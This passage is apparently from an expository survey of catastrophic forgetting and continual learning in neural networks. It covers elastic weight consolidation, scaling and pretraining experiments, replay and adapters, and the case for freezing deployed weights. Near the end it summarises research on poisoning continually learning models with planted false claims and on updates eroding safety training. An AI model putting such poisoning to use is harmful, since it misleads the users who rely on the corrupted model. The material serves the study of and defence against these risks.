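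The evidence for this was thin in 2019. Ahmad said Numenta had shown continual learning only in "isolated settings", and the company was still looking into the branched neurons. Its new paper on sparse deep networks tested their resistance to noise, using digits, small photographs and one-word spoken commands. Ahmad wanted to add principles from neuroscience to existing deep learning systems step by step, rather than abandon deep learning.

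### Whether it stood in the way of general AI

Kirkpatrick and colleagues made this claim most directly, calling forgetting a "key barrier" because a general agent must remember many tasks. They added that real-world tasks may be unlabeled, may switch without warning, and may not recur for a long time. An agent that learned only the current task would therefore lose skills it later needed.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues took a milder view in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They called forgetting "a significant challenge for the development of AI", but discussed it among problems where ideas from neuroscience had already helped. They wrote that EWC, the penalty on changing important weights, let game-playing networks learn continually "at large scale". The main evidence was Kirkpatrick's experiment with ten Atari games, in which EWC agents still scored below a separate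 network for each game. Hassabis and Kumaran also co-wrote the EWC paper, so their opinion is hardly independent.

According to one theory of memory, the hippocampus learns quickly and then trains the slower neocortex. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* that an extended version of this theory would probably continue to provide a framework for "the quest to develop Artificial General Intelligence".

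In *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) called forgetting "a major drawback" of the best deep networks. They focused mainly on robots and other agents that must learn while they act. They considered lifelong learning crucial for such machines and thought it would take extensive research, but they described neural networks as a stepping stone towards more sophisticated AI.

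Their review gives good reasons for caution about the remedies. Researchers had tested most methods on small, labelled datasets, and replay of generated examples mainly on images of digits. The review also describes a harder comparison by Kemker and colleagues, who used photographs of 200 bird species and a large collection of sound clips and found that no method did best on all three of their tests. PathNet, which reserves routes through a network for different tasks, did best when the second task was a scrambled version of the first. EWC did better than PathNet when a network had to learn both pictures and sounds. A system with replay and a separate short-term memory did best when new categories arrived one at a time.

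The psychologist Gary Marcus was among the best-known critics of deep learning, but his case against it did not include forgetting. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor handling of cause and effect. The concern closest to continual learning was that deep learning works best in a stable world. His example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. Marcus concluded that general AI would need other techniques besides deep learning, mainly because networks generalised badly beyond their training data.

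### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the military, announced its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in March 2017. The programme's manager, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, said in the announcement that life had had billions of years to develop ways of learning from experience, and that it almost certainly held "some secrets" that engineers could apply to machines (DARPA, 2017).

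The call for proposals followed in May. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2017), a US group that promotes computing research, DARPA wanted "fundamentally new machine learning approaches". It complained that AI systems could use only what people had programmed or trained into them in advance, and had "no ability to learn from data input during execution time". This complaint is closer to the argument about AI agents that became prominent in 2025 than to McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, because it concerns frozen weights rather than forgetting.

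In *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), DARPA announced the research teams for its lifelong learning programme and asked for systems that adapt continually "without forgetting previous learning". DARPA (2019) explained that training a system on new information overwrote what it had learned before, so engineers had to take the system offline and retrain it on a dataset that included the new material. On this account, developers froze the weights of working systems partly because forgetting made them unsafe to update. Siegelmann said the programme was making "significant progress".

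A funding agency has a reason to describe existing methods as inadequate, and some of the programme's own results did not depend on new principles. Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong learning machines (L2M)*, reported that when his group at HRL Laboratories trained a network on a series of tasks, the network's loss rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. Replay was by then about thirty years old. The group imagined a self-driving car that would learn from its day on the road by "dreaming" while parked.

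Later in the programme, DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* presented work on navigation and game playing and discussed how to move results into deployed systems. But Kudithipudi (2022) and many co-authors, including Siegelmann, wrote that lifelong learning was still "to a large extent unsolved".

### The old argument, premise by premise

None of these texts sets out a complete argument that forgetting showed deep learning could not reach general AI. Pieced together from what they do contain, it would run like this:

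1. General intelligence requires learning throughout life without losing what one already knows.
2. Networks trained by gradient descent lose old skills when they learn new ones.
3. Larger networks of the same kind will lose them too.
4. General AI therefore needs a new principle of learning.

The case for the first premise was mostly that people and animals learn this way, though imperfectly. Parisi and colleagues cite studies in which people, too, seemed to forget catastrophically under certain conditions. The premise also goes further than Kirkpatrick and colleagues' starting point, because an agent can know many tasks without having learned them one after another. Its need for lifelong learning depends on how much it will meet that its developers could not have put in the original training data, and no experiment before 2020 settled how much that would be.

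Experimenters had tested the second premise thoroughly, and had found forgetting in networks with a handful of hidden units and in networks with millions of weights, on arithmetic, word lists, images and video games. But in the best-known tests, researchers trained a network from scratch on tasks with little in common, such as recognizing the same images with their pixels scrambled in different ways. McRae and Hetherington had found in 1993 that prior training removed the forgetting, which suggested that these conditions might matter.

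Much less evidence supported the third premise. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff had tried adding hidden units, but only to tiny networks. Most of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit networks had two hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units, or roughly 0.5 to 5.6 million weights. Their Atari network, the largest in the EWC experiments, had about 6.5 million. That was about a ninth of the 60 million Marcus gives for the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom four years earlier, in 2012.

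To give ordinary training its best chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, including the width of their digit networks, and reported the best result. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training and had seemed to reduce forgetting in earlier work. Ordinary training still failed as the number of tasks grew, so extra width within that range didn't cure forgetting. But because they reported only the best combination, their results don't show whether the wider networks forgot less.

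Their explanation of EWC even gave some reason to doubt the third premise. They argued that spare weights make it likely that a solution to the new task lies near the old one. If so, larger networks should have more room to learn both tasks. Plain gradient descent might still miss such a solution, as it did in the two-weight example, but a network a thousand times larger would not necessarily behave the same way.

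The conclusion depends on what counts as a new principle. EWC was inspired by how the brain protects important connections, but it only adds one term to the loss and still trains the network by gradient descent. If that counts as a new principle, the conclusion is compatible with deep learning reaching general AI. DARPA's call for "fundamentally new" approaches suggests something more radical, but the second and third premises don't show that it is needed. They concern what happens when developers train networks without a remedy for forgetting, and by 2019 there were several partial remedies.

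The predictions were also hard to check. None of these authors named a date by which deep learning would fail or succeed. French's standard for sequential learning was the clearest test, but his review did not use it to make a forecast. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described a barrier that a suitable algorithm would remove, but they did not say how many tasks the algorithm must handle or how much forgetting would be acceptable. DARPA wanted systems that learned during use, got better at their work, applied old skills to new situations and stayed within safety limits. Those were goals for its researchers, and missing them would not have shown that deep learning could never meet them.

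### Training once on everything

Most developers of deep learning avoided the problem by collecting their data before training. The 2012 image network learned about a thousand categories together, from roughly a million images. Other researchers had trained a separate network on each of several Atari games, then used those networks to teach a single network all the games together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that forgetting does not occur under such training.

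Even an agent learning a single Atari game needed its training data mixed, because successive moments in a game are very similar and training on them in order makes learning unstable. DeepMind's agents therefore stored past experience and replayed it during training. Hassabis and colleagues compared this store to "a very primitive hippocampus".

Researchers objected to training on all the data because it took too long to repeat whenever something changed. Parisi and colleagues conceded that retraining from scratch solved forgetting in practice, but called it very inefficient and unsuited to learning in real time. If data arrived in 100 equal batches, a perfect continual learner could train on each batch once, processing 100 in total. A developer who retrained a network from scratch on all the data after each batch arrived would process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 batches. Retraining after every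 tenth batch would cut that to 550, but the network would sometimes be nine batches out of date.

That delay matters little for a program that recognises cats, since cats look much the same from year to year. Parisi and colleagues were thinking of robots that learn by acting in the world and may have no separate training phase. Such a robot has to deal with an unfamiliar obstacle before the next round of retraining.

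## What scale and pretraining did to forgetting

The old argument that forgetting limits neural networks assumed that larger networks would forget as badly as small ones. Most of its evidence also came from networks trained from scratch, although McRae and Hetherington had found in 1993 that prior training could almost remove interference. The network's existing knowledge had constrained how it could encode new items, so its patterns for old and new items overlapped less. Few researchers tested this further until large pretrained networks became common.

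### Image networks with and without pretraining

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image networks of several sizes on about 14 million labelled pictures in roughly 26,000 categories. They fine-tuned each network on five categories of small photographs (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer), and then on five others (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks).

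Vision transformers apply the design behind language models to images. The smallest one tested, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five categories while learning the second five. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a percent. In an earlier study of learning categories in sequence, a different kind of network lost close to 40% with no remedy for forgetting, 20% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 5% with replay. The largest transformer also learned ten groups of ten categories in turn and lost 1.8% per group on average.

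To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a second family of networks, ResNets, with and without pretraining. Pretrained networks usually do better on the first task, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers stopped fine-tuning them early, when their first-task performance matched that of the others. The networks without pretraining still forgot much more of the first task when they learned the second. Among them, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones, so in this test size helped only after pretraining.

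Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, did find a benefit from size alone. They trained networks from scratch on handwritten digits, rotating the images further for each of five tasks. Widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting (the drop from a task's peak accuracy to its final accuracy) from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. Adding layers had no effect or made forgetting worse. This may explain the disagreement with Ramasesh and colleagues, who compared ResNets that differed in depth, not width.

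A loss of 26.7 points is still severe, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that longer training eliminates the benefit of width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found more forgetting in networks trained to high accuracy, because they had more accuracy to lose. Its experiments suggest that practical networks are too narrow to get the protection that theory predicts for extremely wide ones.

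The results for pretrained networks have limits too. In the test with two groups of five categories, the network had separate output units for each group. In another test, the possible answers stayed the same and only the pictures changed, for example from dolphins to whales under the heading "aquatic mammals". Neither test required the network to choose between old and new categories, which is where EWC had failed completely.

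Ramasesh and colleagues also tested the networks on the original 26,000 categories after fine-tuning on the small photographs or on pictures of house numbers.

| Network | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on small photographs | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
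| Transformer, 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Larger transformers forgot less here too. But after learning to read house numbers, the largest transformer still lost over a third of its accuracy, and the largest ResNet lost nearly all of it. These losses matter more than the half a percent to anyone fine-tuning a general-purpose model, because most of such a model's value comes from what it learned during pretraining.

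### Language models taught one task after another

Ramasesh and colleagues ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, training them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size.

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, used longer sequences of tasks. They started with T0, a model already fine-tuned on 50 datasets at once, and taught it eight writing tasks in turn, including simplifying a text, writing a haiku and composing a tweet in the style of a given author. While training on each task, they mixed in 1% of the data from each earlier task, or 1,000 examples out of 100,000.

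At the end of the sequence, the version with 3 billion weights kept 98.0% of the performance it could reach by training on each task separately, and the version with 11 billion kept 99.8%. The larger model also kept most of its accuracy on 12 datasets that were in neither the original training nor the replay, dropping only from 65.6% to 64.4%.

Without any replay, however, learning just one new task made the model catastrophically forget those 12 datasets. Replaying 0.25% of the old data kept its performance on them almost stable. The pretrained model therefore still needed replay, but only a small amount.

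Scialom and colleagues credited pretraining, not size, for the models' resistance to forgetting, because a much smaller pretrained model also kept most of what it learned. On questions about COVID-19, which the models had to answer from memory, the small model's score fell from 54.1 to 49.5, and the score of a model with 3 billion weights fell from 89.9 to 85.8. Their comparison with a network of 3 billion weights and no pretraining is less informative, because that network hardly learned the tasks (it scored 9.6 on haiku, against 63.0 with pretraining) and so had little to forget.

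A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that forgetting grew with size. They took five of the same eight tasks and taught them to BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights, using 100,000 examples per task and going through them three times. They replayed nothing, and they tested general abilities such as school and university subjects, reasoning and reading. For a single test, their measure of forgetting is

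FG = (1/N) Σₘ (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀ × 100%,

where R₀ is the score before the sequence, Rₘ the score after the m-th task and N the number of tasks. In other words, it is the share of the original score that the model has lost, averaged over the sequence. On subject knowledge, the results were as follows.

| BLOOMZ model | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Forgetting (FG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion weights | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
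| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

Most of these questions offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model began only two points above that level and had almost nothing to lose, while the largest began eight points above it and lost nearly all of that lead. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the larger model lost more because it started higher. On the reasoning tests, too, the largest model lost a bigger share of its score than the smallest, but it still finished ahead, at 49.2% against 42.0%.

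This shows that 7 billion weights gave little protection, but not that size makes a network more fragile. Luo and colleagues used many of the same tasks as Scialom and colleagues, but trained without replay and tested broad knowledge. Scialom and colleagues replayed old examples and mostly tested the skills they had replayed. Luo and colleagues also found that mixing 10,000 general instructions into the training helped. One model's score on humanities questions fell from 34.7% to 26.8% without those instructions, but only to 30% with them.

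Later studies also disagree about whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured how well fine-tuned models still predicted pretraining text, and found that small models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress while larger ones retained more. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights as they learned to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size high accuracy on the new task came with substantial losses on the old ones.

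*CapTrack* (2026) tested many abilities after several common kinds of fine-tuning. Smaller models forgot more on some abilities, but for most abilities the paper found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. The kind of training, the data and the ability tested mattered more. The premise that larger networks forget just as badly was therefore too strong, but size alone does not reliably reduce forgetting.

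### Why pretraining and size can help

A pretrained network usually has less to learn, so training moves its weights less. The two-weight network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the effect. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. When training started from (0, 0), learning A and then B left the output on A at 0.5 instead of 1.

Suppose instead that earlier training on related tasks has left the weights at (0.9, −0.9). Learning A moves them to (1, −0.9), so the output on B is 0.1. Learning B then lowers both weights by 0.05, to (0.95, −0.95), so the output on A falls to 0.95. The overlap between the tasks is the same as before, but the forgetting is a tenth as large. If the earlier training had left the weights far from (1, −1), it would not have helped.

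Pretraining may also leave the weights where moving them does less harm. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises work by Mehta and colleagues, who attributed the resilience of pretrained networks to a flatter loss. Near a minimum, moving a weight by a distance d raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature, so if h is a tenth as large, the same movement raises the loss by a tenth as much.

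Width affects forgetting through the angle between the gradients of different tasks. If two tasks' gradients are at right angles, a small training step on one barely changes the loss on the other. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured these angles and found them closer to 90 degrees in wider networks. One reason to expect this is that two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. Real gradients are not random, since related tasks use some of the same weights, so the angles in a trained network have to be measured.

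Ramasesh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the activations of their image networks. Their measure of overlap is zero when the activation patterns for two categories are at right angles. The average overlap between categories from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in its pretrained counterpart. Overlap also fell as pretrained networks got larger. Ramasesh and colleagues call lower overlap only a partial explanation. Their earlier work had found the most forgetting at intermediate overlap, so a drop from high to intermediate overlap need not reduce forgetting by itself.

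Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured interference during pretraining. They added a made-up task to the training text of language models, which had to learn a hidden order among 100 tokens. In one experiment, every hundredth batch included 100 examples of the task, and the batches in between contained only ordinary text. They compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the made-up task, on a scale where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

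In a model with 20 million weights, the value averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights that the task needed. In a model with 1 billion weights, it averaged almost exactly zero and varied much less. The small model repeatedly learned and forgot, while the larger one retained more of what it had learned from each set of examples and could build on it when the next set arrived.

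Their theory, worked out for a simpler linear network, gives a reason. The update from common tasks is at most 2√(λδ), where δ is the part of those tasks the network has not yet learned and λ is the strength of their most important pattern. A larger network can learn more of the common tasks, which makes δ smaller. If δ falls to a quarter of its value, the limit on the update halves, and rare lessons are more likely to survive.

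Some apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse, as the early relearning tests had shown. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that the layers nearest the output cause a disproportionate share of forgetting. If the earlier layers still carry the information, a little retraining can bring the skill back. A network that fails at an old task has therefore not necessarily erased what it learned, but a company using the model still has to notice the failure before it can retrain it.

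### What limits forgetting in current models

Mixing old data into new training remains the most reliable remedy for forgetting, and pretrained models need only a little of it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* predicts how much a model forgets from its size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining data in the mixture. It found that a share of just 1% helps. It also found that larger models lose a smaller fraction of what they learned, but that this loss represents more computing time because their pretraining took so much.

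Many developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the model can generate a substitute. They gave a small instruction-tuned Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. This text is realistic, unlike the random inputs that Robins used, and generating it doesn't require a second network.

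Their training loss is

L_total = L_new + λL_replay,

where λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. For L_replay they compared two options. One was the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the replayed text. The other was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the original model.

Plain fine-tuning on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, lowered the Llama model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on replayed text, which only trains the model to keep its old predictions, almost entirely prevented this, whether the text came from the model itself or from another developer's pretraining data. Using the ordinary loss on the other developer's data made forgetting worse than no replay, probably because the model then had to learn unfamiliar text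 as well as Verilog.

Replay can't help a network that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give a model with 6 million weights at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish while protecting their English. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve only if its English got worse. This matters commercially because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

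Ramasesh and colleagues had found the reverse for images, where longer pretraining reduced forgetting. But they measured how well a network kept a task it had learned after pretraining, while Marek and colleagues measured how much it kept of the pretraining itself. A network could get better at keeping later tasks while losing more of what it learned in pretraining. When Marek and colleagues compared model sizes, replay reduced forgetting far more than extra weights did.

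Smaller training steps also reduce forgetting, but only down to a certain size. Below that, halving the step size doubles the number of steps a model needs to reach the same result, with no further benefit. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use large steps and still avoid most of the forgetting.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. If W is a table of weights in one layer, the model uses W + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

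Fine-tuning with an adapter can forget more than ordinary fine-tuning, even when it learns less. Marek and colleagues found this in a model of 205 million weights, pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematics. The result comes from one model with one step size, so it doesn't show that adapters usually do worse. Many people expect an adapter to forget less because it can make only a limited kind of change, and Lampinen lists such methods among those that probably reduce interference. But the limit applies to the weights, and a small change to the weights can alter the output for every input.

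The source of the training examples also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning usually relies on answers that someone else wrote, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning uses the model's own. *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* traces forgetting to how far training shifts the model's probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence.

Suppose a model gives one correct wording of an answer 60% of the time, another correct wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 30%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct wordings could remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the correct wordings, at about 86% and 14%. Supervised training on examples that all use the rarer wording would raise that wording to 100%. Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence, calculated as Σ q log(q/p) with p for the old probabilities and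 q for the new, is about 0.36 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

On this account, supervised training causes more forgetting only when its examples are far from what the model would have written. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes produces, so it can't teach the name of a new client that the model would never guess.

### What multi-stage training proves

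Lampinen argues that training pipelines would not work if forgetting were severe, which is a strong argument against the oldest form of the claim. After all the later stages of training, a model can still use facts from pretraining, which would be impossible if networks of this size forgot as quickly as McCloskey and Cohen's. Lampinen also thinks earlier research on continual learning went wrong by concentrating on small models. This view agrees with the experiments on pretraining, though less clearly with those on size alone.

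Developers choose the order and mixture of the training data, so they can put general text before specialised material and keep some of the old data in the mix. Lampinen mentions adding an intermediate stage to make the change in data less abrupt, and using a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to discourage the model from drifting too far from the original. Developers can also test each new version and discard a run that damages something important. A successful pipeline therefore shows that large networks can learn in sequence when experts arrange the sequence. Lampinen says only that scale and pretraining have "substantially reduced" forgetting.

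The pipelines also have few stages, and the experiments are not much longer. Ramasesh and colleagues used at most ten tasks in a row. Scialom and colleagues used eight, and ask whether their results would hold for hundreds or thousands. A loss of 1% per task would be hard to notice after eight tasks, but if it compounded, it would leave 37% of the original performance after 100. Nobody has shown that losses compound this way, but short experiments can't rule it out.

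A developer may also miss what a model has lost. A pipeline can work commercially while a rarely used language or skill gets worse, because the product only has to pass the tests its developer runs. *CapTrack* found that forgetting differs from one ability to another, so this is a real possibility.

### Loss of plasticity as a separate problem

None of these remedies guarantees that a network can keep learning. Replay, for example, is meant to protect what a network already knows, so it would not directly address the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found.

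Lampinen gives two replies. The first is that common techniques greatly reduce the problem. Layer normalisation rescales the activations in each layer to keep them within a similar range, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step to stop it growing without limit. Language models already use normalisation and often use weight decay. The second reply comes from researchers who think that abrupt switches between tasks cause much of the effect, and that a network might keep its plasticity if its data changed gradually. Whether that helps in practice depends on the work, since an assistant that moves from one client's accounts to another's faces abrupt switches all day.

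The mild slowdown that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured in language models fits the first reply, since it appeared later in a larger model than in the smallest. Harwani and Zheng (2026) report a more worrying result in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They first trained small image classifiers either on the real task or on pictures with random labels, then gave both groups the same training, mostly on the real task. The small networks that started with random labels never caught up, even though they had by then forgotten most of what they had learned about those labels. In sufficiently large networks, the gap almost disappeared.

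Harwani and Zheng trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. At every size, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models trained on English from the start. They gave the larger models more data, so extra weights might still shrink the gap if the amount of data stayed the same.

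However, unequal amounts of English training weaken their comparison. Every model used English for three quarters of the steps in the second half of training, so the English-first models spent 87.5% of all their training on English and the others 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng say the models trained long enough to mostly stop improving, but some of the gap may reflect less training on English.

The same doubt applies to their remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of the training steps with English examples from the beginning. It narrowed the gap and improved average performance over English and the other material, but it also raised the share of English to about 56%. The developer also needs some of the later data at the start. This is possible in pretraining, but not for a system that must learn from tasks it has not yet been given.

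## Why deployed models do not update their weights

Developers can now teach a large network new things with little forgetting if they replay some old data and check the result, but they still freeze a model's weights when they release it. Forgetting is part of the reason, because a model learning unattended would have nobody to choose its data or reject bad updates. Companies would have other reasons to freeze the weights even if forgetting disappeared.

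### The cost of private weights

A company could let its assistant remember each user's corrections by giving every user a separate copy of the weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, so copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes, or one exabyte. Some models are larger, such as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.78 trillion weights, according to the newsletter writer erogol.

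Running a private copy of the model for each user would also cost more than sharing one. To produce a token, the processors must read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that they all share one reading. If a network uses all of its trillion weights for every token, stored at one byte each, and 100 users share a batch, each step reads one terabyte, or 10 gigabytes per user. With private copies, the same step would read 100 terabytes. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers these figures, but sharing is still much cheaper.

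Low-rank adapters take far less memory than a full copy of the model for each user. The adapter in the earlier example, with 16 columns and 16 rows, adds 262,144 weights to a table of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 0.4%. At that ratio, each user's adapter for a trillion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and a million adapters take up 4 petabytes instead of an exabyte. Users can still share a batch, because each layer computes Wx + BAx and only the small second term uses different weights for each user. The 100 users would need about 1.4 terabytes of weights per step.

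The software for this exists. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model's adapter every night and loaded the new version onto the unchanged model in the morning. Training on a token takes roughly three times the computation of reading it, so private adapters and frequent updates to one shared model are affordable, though a full private copy for everyone is not. But adapters may not have the capacity to learn a whole profession. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend the recipes but not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

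### Working out what to learn

The office manager's correction was unusually clear, but it still left unclear whether the rule also covers quotes and receipts. Most users give less information. They fix the mistake themselves, or thank the assistant and leave.

Kongsilp studied the effects of training a model on such reactions for weeks or months. Language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights did 30 simulated tasks a day, such as buying a product that matched a request. Each night, training reinforced the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model to read the simulated user's reaction. One version misclassified polite thanks after a failure as approval, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after one night's training.

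A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this check, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes for two weeks. By day 60, those runs had fallen to the level of self-judging. The accepted examples were still mostly correct, and Kongsilp attributes the decline to there being too few of them.

In simulated customer service, the customers could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The model that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which a customer had thanked the agent. Larger models would presumably read people better than these small ones, but that wouldn't help when users don't know the agent has failed, as when a manager overlooks a wrong tax rate and approves the invoice.

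One person also supplies little data. Suppose an update raises the share of answers a user accepts from 50% to 51%. An acceptance rate measured from n yes-or-no verdicts has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points for 100 verdicts and half a point for 10,000. A user who gives ten verdicts a day would take almost three years to give 10,000. A service with a million such users collects that many in about a minute and a half.

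A correction in words contains far more information than a yes or no, so it shouldn't take 10,000 of them to change how a model handles an invoice. But a trainer still has to turn each correction into training examples and decide where it applies. So the shortage of reliable feedback is a serious obstacle to learning from one user, but less of one for a company that can pool feedback from many.

### False lessons and leaked ones

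Pooling what a model learns from its users lets any of them change it for everyone. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) describes a 2016 chatbot that learned from its users, who corrupted it within a day. The paper also cites Hilel and colleagues, who showed that one user with no special access could plant lasting false facts in a model through prompts and ratings.

Some recent methods select the claims with the highest surprise, measured as the average of −log P over a claim's tokens. This selects new facts, but it also selects false claims, because a model that has learned the truth assigns them a low probability. Metales and Grabenheinrich trained adapters for three small language models on a mixture of true and false claims. After training on claims selected by surprise, one of the models asserted 84–93% of the false claims it had been shown, depending on how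 common they were. Selecting claims at random did little better. When the false claims were about facts the model had already learned, it asserted 99.5% of them with selection by surprise and 89% with random selection.

The usual safeguards had gaps. Testing the updated model on unrelated knowledge didn't filter out lies, because a lie about one fact barely affects the others. A judge that checked every claim removed lies only to the extent that it was accurate, and real language-model judges also rejected true claims without a source. Comparing claims with the original model's beliefs caught many lies but hardly distinguished them from genuine changes in the same kind of fact. Trusted sources solved that problem, but when the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system did worse than the judge alone.

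A developer who spends months vetting training data can keep out much of the bad data, but a model that learns within hours from anyone who writes to it is more exposed. Training a private adapter for each user limits the damage, because a user who teaches the assistant nonsense mostly harms their own copy.

Giving each customer a private adapter also helps with privacy. If a firm discusses an unannounced merger with an assistant and the AI company trains a shared model on the conversation, the model may reveal the merger to a competitor. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports a less obvious risk, that even harmless fine-tuning can break a model's ability to tell which information belongs in which setting. With a private adapter, what the model learns from a customer stays with that customer, provided the software never loads the wrong file, and the AI company can erase it by deleting that file.

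Even within an organisation, an adapter trained on all of a firm's documents might reveal one employee's salary to another, whereas a document store can check permissions each time someone opens a file. Training a separate adapter for each customer avoids sharing data between customers, but each adapter then has only that customer's sparse and unreliable feedback to learn from.

### Testing a model that changes

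*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model has benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes approval from an outside body. These all apply to one particular set of weights, so after an update they no longer describe the model in use.

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan made a similar point in a keynote at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* She said that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that stays the same. At Davos in January 2026, according to the publication Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi recalled that machine learning students are taught never to mix training and testing. If models learn after deployment, she said, "all the safety tests that we did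 previously may not be valid anymore". The comparison is a little loose, because students learn the rule to avoid inflating test scores, while the problem here is that the network changes after it is tested.

An average score can hide new failures caused by an update. In the driving benchmark *ContinualDrive* (2026), an update to a program that plans a car's route through traffic changed the outcome, from success to failure or the reverse, in 26–29% of the scenarios it wasn't aimed at. The overall success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. For example, if 27 of 100 outcomes change and the success rate falls by one point, 13 scenarios have improved and 14 have got worse.

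Updates can also weaken a model's safety training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour because malicious users poison its data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that passing tests before an update guarantees nothing about a model's behaviour afterwards, but their proof doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause failures.

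In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that fixed weights had made alignment easier because every deployed agent is in effect the same one. He doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe, perhaps under an international agreement. He was sceptical of his own idea, but thought it "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

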